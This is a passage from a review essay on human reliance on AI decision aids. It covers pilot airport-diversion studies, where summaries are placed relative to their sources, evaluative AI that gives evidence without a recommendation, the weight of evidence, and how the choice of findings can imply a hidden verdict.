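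One workflow in that paper has the AI analyse the case first. It ranks the possible diagnoses, lists the evidence against each, and only later invites the clinician to upload their own reasoning for comparison. This stops the clinician's reasoning from influencing the AI's analysis, but a clinician who has read the ranking can no longer form an independent view. To keep both judgements independent, the clinician and the AI must each commit to an answer before seeing the other's.

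*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they disagree, another person decides without seeing the AI's answer. This generally produced more accurate decisions than giving people the AI's advice. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, it also did better than advice with explanations, except where people were no more accurate than a coin flip.

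A simple calculation shows why human skill matters. Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the method's accuracy is

*ha* + *h* × [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

The first term is the proportion of cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The bracket is the proportion in which they disagree, and the second person settles a fraction *h* of those correctly. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, they disagree in 26% of cases and the method is right about 93% of the time, which is better than either alone. If people are right only 50% of the time, the method's accuracy falls to 70%, and following the AI would be better.

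The calculation is optimistic, because the cases on which a person and an AI disagree are probably harder than average for the second person too. The method also needs a second person who is free to help. A cockpit has a second pilot, but to break a tie fairly, that pilot would have to stay out of the first discussion during an emergency.

### Hints that begin before the emergency

Zhang and colleagues point out that forcing leaves people without help while they form their own judgement. In their diversion study, they tried giving that help earlier, during normal flight, so that pilots would already know the surrounding airports when something went wrong. They compared four versions of the tool, with eight professional pilots using each:

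| Version | Normal flight | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Tool unavailable | Map, table and raw information, with no highlights |
| Recommendations | Tool unavailable | Airports ranked, with up to three recommended |
| Continuous hints | Possible limitations highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the type of emergency |
| Both | Possible limitations highlighted | Airports ranked, with up to three recommended |

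The hints were yellow and red highlights in the table of airports. The software might highlight a wet runway during normal flight, for example, while a crosswind of 16 knots might become a concern only after an engine failure. When the pilot entered the type of emergency, the software marked any new hints with a black border. The version with hints alone never ranked the airports by suitability. It listed them by flying time unless the pilot chose another order.

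Each pilot sat alone in a simulated Airbus A320 with the tool on a tablet and worked through the same three emergencies in the same order, thinking aloud. The first was an engine failure after take-off from Geneva, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose the airport the software recommended, Paris Charles de Gaulle. The second was a passenger's heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe.

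In the second emergency, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, as the software did, because it was about ten minutes closer. They included seven of the eight baseline pilots, so the software's influence can't explain the choice. The researchers had expected pilots to disagree with the software, because four pilots they consulted beforehand preferred to stay in Europe.

The versions did affect how pilots reached these decisions. After the engine failure, all eight pilots who had only recommendations started from the recommended airports, while six of the eight who had only hints came up with their own options. In the medical emergency, pilots who had seen hints during the flight often had a plan ready. Those who then received a recommendation could use it to confirm the plan, whereas pilots who had only recommendations tended to take the top recommended airport and look for problems with it.

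### Did the hints reduce overreliance?

In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, which is near Hamburg and had good weather. But it had no information about traffic, and Hanover was running out of space because other flights to Hamburg were also diverting there. If a pilot asked about traffic or mentioned that it might be a problem, the researchers told them Hanover was filling up. They counted a pilot as overreliant if the pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic at all.

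| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic | Avoided Hanover only for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuous hints | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues compared each of the other three versions with the baseline. Only the difference for recommendations was statistically significant, with a 2% probability of a result at least that extreme by chance. This is fairly good evidence that recommendations made pilots more likely to choose Hanover, but it is weaker than it looks because the test counted only differences in the expected direction and the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons.

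The results are much weaker evidence on whether hints are safer than recommendations, which is the choice a designer would face. Six pilots chose Hanover with recommendations and four with hints. If the two versions had the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 30% of the time. Three pilots chose Hanover with the combined version, and the same calculation comparing it with recommendations alone gives about 16%. If the true rates of choosing Hanover were 75% and 50%, an experiment would need nearly 60 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

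Zhang and colleagues also conclude that continuous hints helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system. The most direct measure is how many pilots thought of traffic, which the software left out. Three did with hints alone, almost the same as the two with recommendations alone. Five did with hints and recommendations together, the same number as with the baseline. Two of the baseline pilots avoided Hanover without thinking of traffic, perhaps because they already preferred Berlin and had no reason to examine Hanover closely.

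The pilots' comments are more informative than these small counts. In the recommendations group, the two pilots who thought of traffic were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and come up with their own options. This fits the idea that forward reasoning helps people notice what the software has missed. It doesn't establish the cause, because pilots who think more independently may be more likely both to ignore a recommendation and to think of traffic.

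The hints also misled some pilots. The software marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and several other airports in red. Baseline pilots who saw the same information without the colour either commented briefly that it was not critical or didn't mention it. Many pilots who saw the red found it hard to ignore, even though they too judged the runways safe. One said it had made him look more closely at Hanover. A highlight meant to direct attention can therefore bias pilots against an airport. A neutral colour for minor limitations might have avoided this, but the researchers did not test one.

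### Decision times and pilots' opinions

After the engine failure, pilots decided faster with all three AI versions than with the baseline, by an average of 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with hints and 119 with both. The differences between the three AI versions were not significant. In the medical emergency, pilots with both decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone. Zhang and colleagues count this difference as significant at a 10% threshold, but it was not significant at the usual 5%. When Hamburg closed and pilots had plenty of time, the versions made no significant difference to decision time.

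The evidence that combining hints and recommendations speeds up decisions therefore comes mainly from one emergency. Pilots were never significantly faster with recommendations alone than with hints alone, which is surprising because the recommendations were meant to save them the work of comparing airports. The likely reason is that pilots who had not prepared still had to check the recommendation.

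Timing started when a pilot opened the tool or switched it to emergency mode, so it excluded the time that pilots with hints had already spent looking at airports. This is the right measure for an emergency, because a minute of preparation at cruising altitude matters much less than a minute with a sick passenger. But it means that pilots with hints did some of the work earlier, and may not have done less in total.

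In interviews, all the pilots accepted the hints, although seven said the highlights had to make sense to be useful. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was the quick overview of information, which even the baseline version provided.

Some pilots edited the criteria to see how the ranking changed. If their favourite airport moved to the top, they took that as confirmation. This is a poor cross-check, because they had adjusted the criteria until the software gave the answer they wanted. One pilot couldn't get his favourite to the top, and this prompted him to think further about his choice. Editing the criteria may therefore be more useful when it doesn't produce the ranking the pilot wants.

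Several pilots suggested showing recommendations only after they had made their own decision. One compared this to good practice in a two-pilot crew, where the captain avoids giving an opinion first so that the first officer will offer an independent one. The study could not test this comparison because each pilot worked alone. In a real crew, the second pilot might have thought of the traffic in Hanover, or the two might have reassured each other that the recommendation was fine.

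### Putting a summary before or after its sources

An AI system that only summarises reports can also provide the first answer an operator sees. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested how a summary's position affected 278 online participants who were choosing products for a friend. Participants read a product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers made some summaries and sets of reviews positive and others negative, so the two sometimes conflicted.

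On average, the summary moved people's opinion of the product by about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had a similar influence whether they came first or second. When the two conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews.

Part of this may be sensible, because someone who has already read the reviews has less to learn from a summary of them. But participants also underestimated the summary's influence. It changed their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only about 16%.

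Choosing a dog leash or a camera differs from operator work, and the participants had no training, no deadline and nothing at stake. The researchers had also made the summaries more one-sided than real ones usually are. They showed everyone both the summary and the reviews, which probably makes the reviews look like a better safeguard than they would be in practice, because a person who is satisfied with the summary may never open them. The result is a reason to test a design that shows a few original entries from an incident log or a patient's record before the summary, but it is not evidence that the design would work.

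### When there is no time to decide first

Independent judgement takes time. In the 2021 experiment, forcing stopped people from following the AI in about 16 of every 100 cases where it was wrong. If an aid is wrong 5% of the time, the same effect would prevent eight errors in 1,000 recommendations. If deciding first takes an extra minute each time, operators would spend a little over two hours for each error they avoid. That may be worthwhile in a pathology laboratory. In an emergency, whether the operator has a minute to spare matters more than the average time per error avoided.

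Swaroop and colleagues studied the effect of time pressure. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying rules to their symptoms. Some saw an AI recommendation first, some saw it after making their own decision, some saw a mixture of the two, and some had no AI. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure were faster when the recommendation came first, but they also overrelied on it more. People without time pressure did not show this pattern. A design that tests well without time pressure may therefore be riskier in an emergency, when saving time matters most.

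An earlier experiment with 159 people suggests that the effect can continue after the time pressure ends. People who had worked against a timer behaved much the same after the researchers removed it. An operator who gets used to taking quick advice during a busy hour might keep doing so when there is more time.

Some people were also more prone to overreliance than others, and their behaviour in the first half of a session predicted their behaviour in the second. Swaroop and colleagues suggest showing these people the advice later, to slow them down. In real work, though, a designer could identify them only if the aid had made enough known mistakes.

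Critiquing may be easier to fit into an emergency, because operators can start acting while the software checks their plan. *Critiquing* (1996) describes TraumaTIQ, which evaluated the plans of doctors treating severe injuries and was designed to comment before a problem occurred, even with incomplete information. Its assessments helped predict how judges rated the cases overall. This suggests the software could recognise weak plans, but it doesn't show that its comments improved the doctors' decisions. A comment also has to arrive before the doctor carries out the step it concerns.

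The other option is to think through the decision before the emergency, as the pilots with continuous hints did. Their preparation was most useful for the heart attack, when they needed the nearest suitable airport and had often already picked it out. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine, and had to reassess the airports because the aircraft had moved on. When Hamburg closed, they needed an airport near their destination. They had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, so their plans no longer applied, but they had time to start again. With an urgent problem they had not prepared for, they would have had to rely on a recommendation they had little time to check, or delay the decision while they worked out their own.

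## Giving evidence without a recommendation

A decision aid can leave out the recommendation and instead give evidence about whichever answers the operator is considering. This differs from asking operators to decide first, which only delays the recommendation.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues for giving evidence without a recommendation by describing two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to decide and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. Miller thinks most AI decision aids work like Bluster, and that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation. His alternative, *evaluative AI*, gives evidence for and against each hypothesis a person considers, without picking one.

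When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which they preferred, only three chose Bluster. This doesn't show that Prudence leads to better decisions, since the Delft helicopter pilots preferred the display that led to their worst choices in unusual situations.

Miller sketches how the idea might work for a doctor examining a patch of skin with seven possible diagnoses. The software highlights three plausible ones. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, and sees that the patch's location, colour, scarring and bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at the evidence for and against melanoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

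This display arranges the evidence around a hypothesis the doctor has picked, whereas a status display shows everyone the same description of the situation. The Navy's evidence panel had a layout similar to this display's but started from the software's own assessment.

Miller supports the idea with a 2003 study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first hypothesis did poorly, but those who stayed open to every possibility did not do much better. Those who quickly settled on a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. A display based on this result would let operators start with their own hunch and would make the evidence against it easy to find.

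Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore the options, so it would not suit an aircraft stall close to the ground. He also expects it to take more mental effort than a recommendation, and he concedes that people who ignore an AI system's explanations might ignore its evidence too.

### Weight of evidence

To sort findings into those for and those against a hypothesis, software needs a measure of what each finding is worth. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the *weight of evidence*, which is the logarithm of how much likelier a finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

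weight = log [ P(finding if the hypothesis is true) / P(finding if it is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the finding makes no difference. With logarithms to base 2, each positive unit doubles the odds and each negative unit halves them.

Suppose an alarm sounds in a chemical plant and the controller suspects a leaking pipe. The pressure is falling, which happens in 80% of leaks but only 10% of other alarms. The moisture sensor on the floor reads dry, which happens in 20% of leaks and 80% of other alarms.

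| Finding | Probability if leaking | Probability if not | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure is falling | 80% | 10% | 8 | +3 |
| Floor sensor is dry | 20% | 80% | 1/4 | −2 |
| Both | 16% | 8% | 2 | +1 |

The two weights add up to +1, so together the findings double the odds of a leak. Whether a leak is now likely depends also on how often alarms are due to leaks. If one alarm in five is, the odds were 1 to 4 and are now 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. There probably isn't a leak, even though the evidence favours one. A controller who saw only the weights and took a positive total to mean a leak would be wrong two times out of three in such cases.

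Adding weights also requires the findings to be independent of each other, both when there is a leak and when there isn't. If software added another +3 for a second gauge on the same pressure sensor, the total would reach +4 and multiply the odds by 16, although the controller had learned nothing new. Le and colleagues' model assumes this kind of independence.

A finding can also have a large weight even though an expert would consider it irrelevant. For example, if dense hair in a skin image had a high weight, a doctor should ignore it. Le and colleagues therefore describe the person's judgement as a second sum, in which each weight is multiplied by how important the person thinks the finding is. Ignoring the hair amounts to giving it an importance of zero.

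### A test with house prices

Le and colleagues tested evaluative AI with 302 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of the house, such as its age, location and quality of construction. They expressed their judgement by dividing 100 points among the three price ranges. The researchers selected the houses so that the AI model's prediction was wrong for half of them. They compared three displays:

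- The *recommendation* display named the predicted price range and gave the weight of each feature for that range.
- The *explanation-only* display gave the same weights but hid the prediction, so people did not know which range the weights referred to.
- The *evidence* display let people see the weights for each of the three ranges and hid the prediction.

The researchers scored the judgements using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability a person states and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better.

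| | Recommendation | Explanation only | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People given the evidence display had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups, and took no longer. They overrelied on the AI much less than people given recommendations, though they rejected slightly more of its correct predictions.

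The explanation-only group agreed with wrong predictions just as rarely as the evidence group, so hiding the prediction seems to account for the whole drop in overreliance. Showing the evidence for all three price ranges instead helped people miss fewer of the correct answers. But no group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have agreed with a wrong prediction by coincidence. Even random guesses among the three ranges would match it a third of the time.

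Whether the evidence display is better also depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with the recommendation, the evidence display prevented about 21 agreements per 100 wrong predictions and added about 7 disagreements per 100 right ones. If those rates stayed the same for a better model, the two effects would cancel out when the model was right about 76% of the time. Above that, the evidence display would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more harm than rejecting a right one.

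In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices in writing. People with the evidence display mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups. For one house, the evidence for the low and medium ranges was about equally strong, and several noticed this and said they were torn. A recommendation would have hidden that uncertainty. For another house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and everyone chose medium, but the price was high. The model's evidence contained the same mistake as its prediction, so hiding the prediction did not protect people from it.

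### A test with incomes

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, reached a less encouraging result. His 375 participants, recruited online in Germany, used 20 characteristics, such as age, education and part-time work, to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. The four were drawn from a set of 20 people, and the AI model would have been right about 15 of that set. The model's evidence showed how much each characteristic had raised or lowered its estimate.

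Four groups each had a different kind of help, and a fifth had none. In the evaluative AI group, people clicked one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

| Group | People | Brier score | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence displayed | 64 | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
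| Recommendation and evidence displayed | 81 | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evaluative AI (evidence on request) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The groups' Brier scores did not differ significantly, but the evaluative AI group had the worst average, close to the 0.250 that people would have scored by answering 50% every time. Only 57 of its 91 members opened both sets of evidence for all four people. Groups that received evidence, whether automatically or on request, took significantly longer than those without it.

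Kornowicz then asked participants how they had decided. Of those without AI, 92% mentioned at least one personal characteristic, compared with 55% of the evaluative AI group. Kornowicz suggests that people with AI had left some of the thinking to it. Or they may have considered as many characteristics but written about the AI instead.

### Why the two results differ

The accuracy of the two AI models may explain much of the conflict. Le and colleagues compared the evidence with recommendations that were wrong half the time, so hiding them was bound to help many people. The model in the income experiment was right 75% of the time, close to the level at which the benefits and harms in the house-price experiment would cancel out. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that Kornowicz may have found no gain because little was possible. His model was also only slightly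 better than unaided people, scoring 0.178 to their 0.200 (lower is better).

The format of the evidence differed too. People had six features to consider for a house and 20 characteristics for an income. Kornowicz added written descriptions after finding in a pretest that people did not understand bar charts well. The descriptions should have made his evidence clearer, but they also gave people more to read. People in the house-price experiment saw some evidence from the start, whereas the evaluative AI group in the income experiment saw none until they clicked. The group that saw the same evidence without clicking scored better on average, but not significantly.

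The difference in bonuses is a less convincing explanation. Le and colleagues paid £2 for at least nine correct answers out of 12, while Kornowicz offered up to £6 for accuracy on only four estimates, to imitate an important and infrequent decision. If incentives were the main reason for the conflict, his participants should have studied the evidence more carefully. But four estimates gave them little practice with the display, and each person's score depended heavily on luck. Kornowicz chose his sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so he could easily have missed the smaller gain found in the house-price experiment. However, his evaluative AI group had the worst average, so a larger sample would not necessarily have shown a benefit.

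### Withholding the verdict

Evaluative AI involves three design decisions that people often treat as one: whether to withhold the recommendation, which evidence to show, and how to get people to read it.

A year before Miller's proposal, Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested the effect of withholding the recommendation. They ran three online experiments with 251, 268 and 221 people. Participants were mostly unpaid volunteers in the first two and paid workers in the third. They decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat. A simulated AI system gave a recommendation with an explanation, gave both only after the person had made an initial choice, or gave an explanation alone. A typical explanation was that avocados are a significant source of fat. Later, participants answered a new question about the same fact without help.

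The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved. For example, someone who rose from 50% to 65% correct achieved 30% of the possible improvement. In each experiment, they compared the AI with telling people only whether their answers were right.

| What the AI gave | Learning with the AI | Learning from right-or-wrong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 21% | 19% |
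| Recommendation and explanation after an initial choice | 12% | 16% |
| Explanation alone | 34% | 14% |

People made better choices while they had any of the three kinds of help, but only those who received the explanation alone learned significantly more than people who received right-or-wrong feedback. A replication gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina think people given only the explanation had to process it to reach an answer, whereas those given a recommendation could just accept it. Making an initial choice did not significantly improve learning, although it had reduced overreliance in earlier research.

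This learning might help an operator recognise a bad recommendation later, but the experiments didn't test that, because the simulated AI was always right. The participants also had no special expertise in nutrition, and green arrows drew attention to the explanation only when there was no recommendation.

Withholding a recommendation helps only if people can make sense of the remaining information without it. In the house-price experiment, people who received only explanations did not do well, and Le and colleagues suggest that this was because the explanations were harder to connect to an answer. Someone who knows that avocados are fatty can look for the meal with avocado, but a weight of +2 for a house's age is of little use to someone who doesn't know which price range it supports.

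### Choosing which evidence to show

In most of these experiments, software chose and weighed the evidence, but in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026), users chose it themselves. People compared two options by uncovering facts about them one at a time. There were two studies with 54 people each, the first online and the second with participants from a university mailing list. One group worked alone. The other two could write notes and ask an AI assistant to summarise them, briefly for one group and in detail for the other. The assistant then asked what they still needed to know, but never recommended an option. In the second study, people lost points for each fact they uncovered and earned points for choosing the better option. People with the assistant chose the better option significantly more often, especially when important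 and unimportant facts came in random order. They also uncovered more facts and switched between the options more often. Those with detailed summaries were more likely to compare the options systematically, while those with brief ones more often switched back and forth without a clear pattern.

This is one of the clearer signs that software can broaden people's search without recommending an answer. But the assistant combined note-taking, summaries and questions, and any of these might have caused the improvement. People did not stop searching at a significantly better point with brief summaries than with detailed ones, although the researchers see a tendency in that direction.

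Letting operators choose the evidence also has a drawback, because a summary of their own notes can't include a report they never opened. If a pilot has noted the weather at an airport but not the official notice about its runway, the assistant will summarize only the weather. The question about what the pilot still needs to know may therefore be the most useful part of the design.

### Getting people to read the evidence

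Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied what people read when checking facts with AI. Each of 208 people recruited online assessed eight claims. For each one, an AI system gave its verdict and its degree of certainty, and participants could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Both documents were opened for every claim by 64% of participants, and only three people opened none. The share who opened every document was 83% in the group without an explanation, and 55% and 57% in the other two. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, with no significant difference between the groups.

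The written explanations therefore reduced how much people read without making them noticeably worse at judging the verdict. Perhaps the explanations included enough of the documents for people to spot a mistake. It is less clear whether access to the documents made people more careful, because everyone had access.

Convenience is probably part of why people read the documents so often. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. In Warren and colleagues' own study, the documents opened on the same screen, and the task was to assess a claim. In early trials, people were so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. What people read depended on the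 question they had to answer as well as on the display. As in the space-capsule experiments, people can also open a source without taking it in.

### Tests with trained professionals

All these experiments used volunteers or paid online workers, and the tasks required no professional training. The studies of trained people had more mixed results, and none directly tested evaluative AI.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort rather than talent. They worked without AI, with only the AI's label ("correct" or "incorrect"), and with the label plus written reasoning, highlighted passages or both. Each person judged 20 examples in each condition, and the label was right for 16. Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance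 and reduced underreliance, while highlights had no significant effect on either. Neither significantly changed accuracy, but both made people slower. The tutors took about 6 seconds per example with the label alone and 10 to 12 seconds with reasoning or highlights.

| | Tutors wrong when the AI was wrong | Online participants wrong when the AI was wrong | Tutors wrong when the AI was right | Online participants wrong when the AI was right |
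|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Label only | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Label and reasoning | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| Label and highlights | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| All three | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

In the cases where the AI was wrong, people working without it were also wrong more than half the time, so the label alone raised the error rate by only 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 for the others.

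The tutors rejected more of the wrong labels than the online participants did, but also more of the right ones, and they were slightly less accurate overall. Without AI, the tutors were no better at this task than the online participants, so they had no extra skill for telling right labels from wrong ones, and the result doesn't show that expertise is a handicap. The label appeared whenever people had AI support, so the experiment tested ways of explaining a label but didn't test AI support without one.

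Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They observed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four real patients, three with AI support and one without. The doctors saw various combinations of eight kinds of cue, including unusual features of the case, predicted risks, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and a recommended treatment. The cues led them to consider treatments they had not thought of, resolve contradictions in a patient's record, or reconsider a plan. One cue highlighted a patient's history of heart valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw it looked for more evidence and concluded that the disease was no longer a problem and that she could tolerate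 more fluid.

This is close to what Miller hopes for, because the doctors investigated the cue and reached the opposite conclusion to the one it suggested. But the study did not measure whether the doctors' plans were better for the patients. Thinking aloud may also have made the doctors more careful than they would be on a busy ward. Some said they would want to see unusual features only after forming their own impression, or when a patient was not improving.

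In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian hospital project for 18 months. The project's software estimated an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried it with nine infants and saw each estimate only after they had decided on further treatment. They came to trust the software when they could compare its estimates with their own assessments, and a simple graph of the prediction helped them do so. Technical explanations of how the model worked had not satisfied them. Because these clinicians did receive a prediction, the study supports making predictions easy to examine but provides little evidence about withholding them. Its evidence is also limited to trust among only three clinicians and doesn't show whether their decisions were accurate.

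### How evidence can imply a verdict

Software can push people towards an answer without stating it. If someone is asked which of two meals has more fat, and only one contains avocado, telling them that avocados are fatty practically gives them the answer. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, the implied answer was always right. If the software made mistakes, this kind of hidden recommendation could mislead people.

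Merely listing an option may change what people consider. In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, every version of the AI support for one patient mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid from the body. Of the 19 doctors who had AI support for this patient, 12 considered starting diuretics, and nine of those 12 gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered starting them. If the mention had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 6% of the time. The mention may have been a useful reminder.

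Information about colleagues can have the same effect. One doctor was inclined to stop a patient's fluids and give diuretics until the display showed that "pretty much nobody did that" for similar patients. The doctor then looked for other ways to deal with the excess fluid. The display reported only how often other doctors had made that choice, but a doctor under pressure may take what most others did as advice, even if they were all wrong or their patients differed in some important way.

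Choosing which true findings to show can have an even stronger effect. Suppose six independent findings bear on whether a pipe is leaking, with weights of +3, +2, +1, −1, −2 and −3. The weights add up to zero, so together the findings leave the odds of a leak unchanged. If the screen has room for only four findings and the software shows the first four, their weights total +5. The evidence shown then seems to multiply the odds of a leak by 32, although all four findings are true and one counts against a leak.

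A rule to show equal numbers of findings for and against would not solve this. If three findings were weighted +3 and three were weighted −0.1, a balanced list would make an almost settled question look open. Displaying the weights would help, but would also make a verdict easier to work out. In the house-price experiment, the three price ranges were equally common in the data, so anyone could in principle have found the hidden prediction by adding up the weights for each range.

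Shortening the list of options is another form of selection. Miller suggests highlighting the few most likely diagnoses without their probabilities, so that people don't fixate on the first. The display then recommends a set of answers instead of one. If it highlights three of seven diagnoses, a doctor may compare those three carefully and miss the correct one among the other four.

Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. Their participants often noticed when an explanation did not match the documents, but this would be harder with longer or more complex documents. Participants also tended to trust documents that contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed the sources' names.

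A designer could test for a hidden recommendation by showing the evidence display, without the raw data, to people who know the field and asking which answer it seems to recommend. If nearly all of them name the same answer, operators are probably getting an unstated recommendation too. That may be acceptable when the evidence is one-sided, but the designer should still expect some of the overreliance that an open recommendation causes.

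Showing the strongest finding on each side, and the number of findings left out, would reduce the effect of choosing which findings to show and make it clear to operators that there is more to look at. It would not help with the house whose evidence all supported the wrong price, because the error was in the model that produced the evidence.
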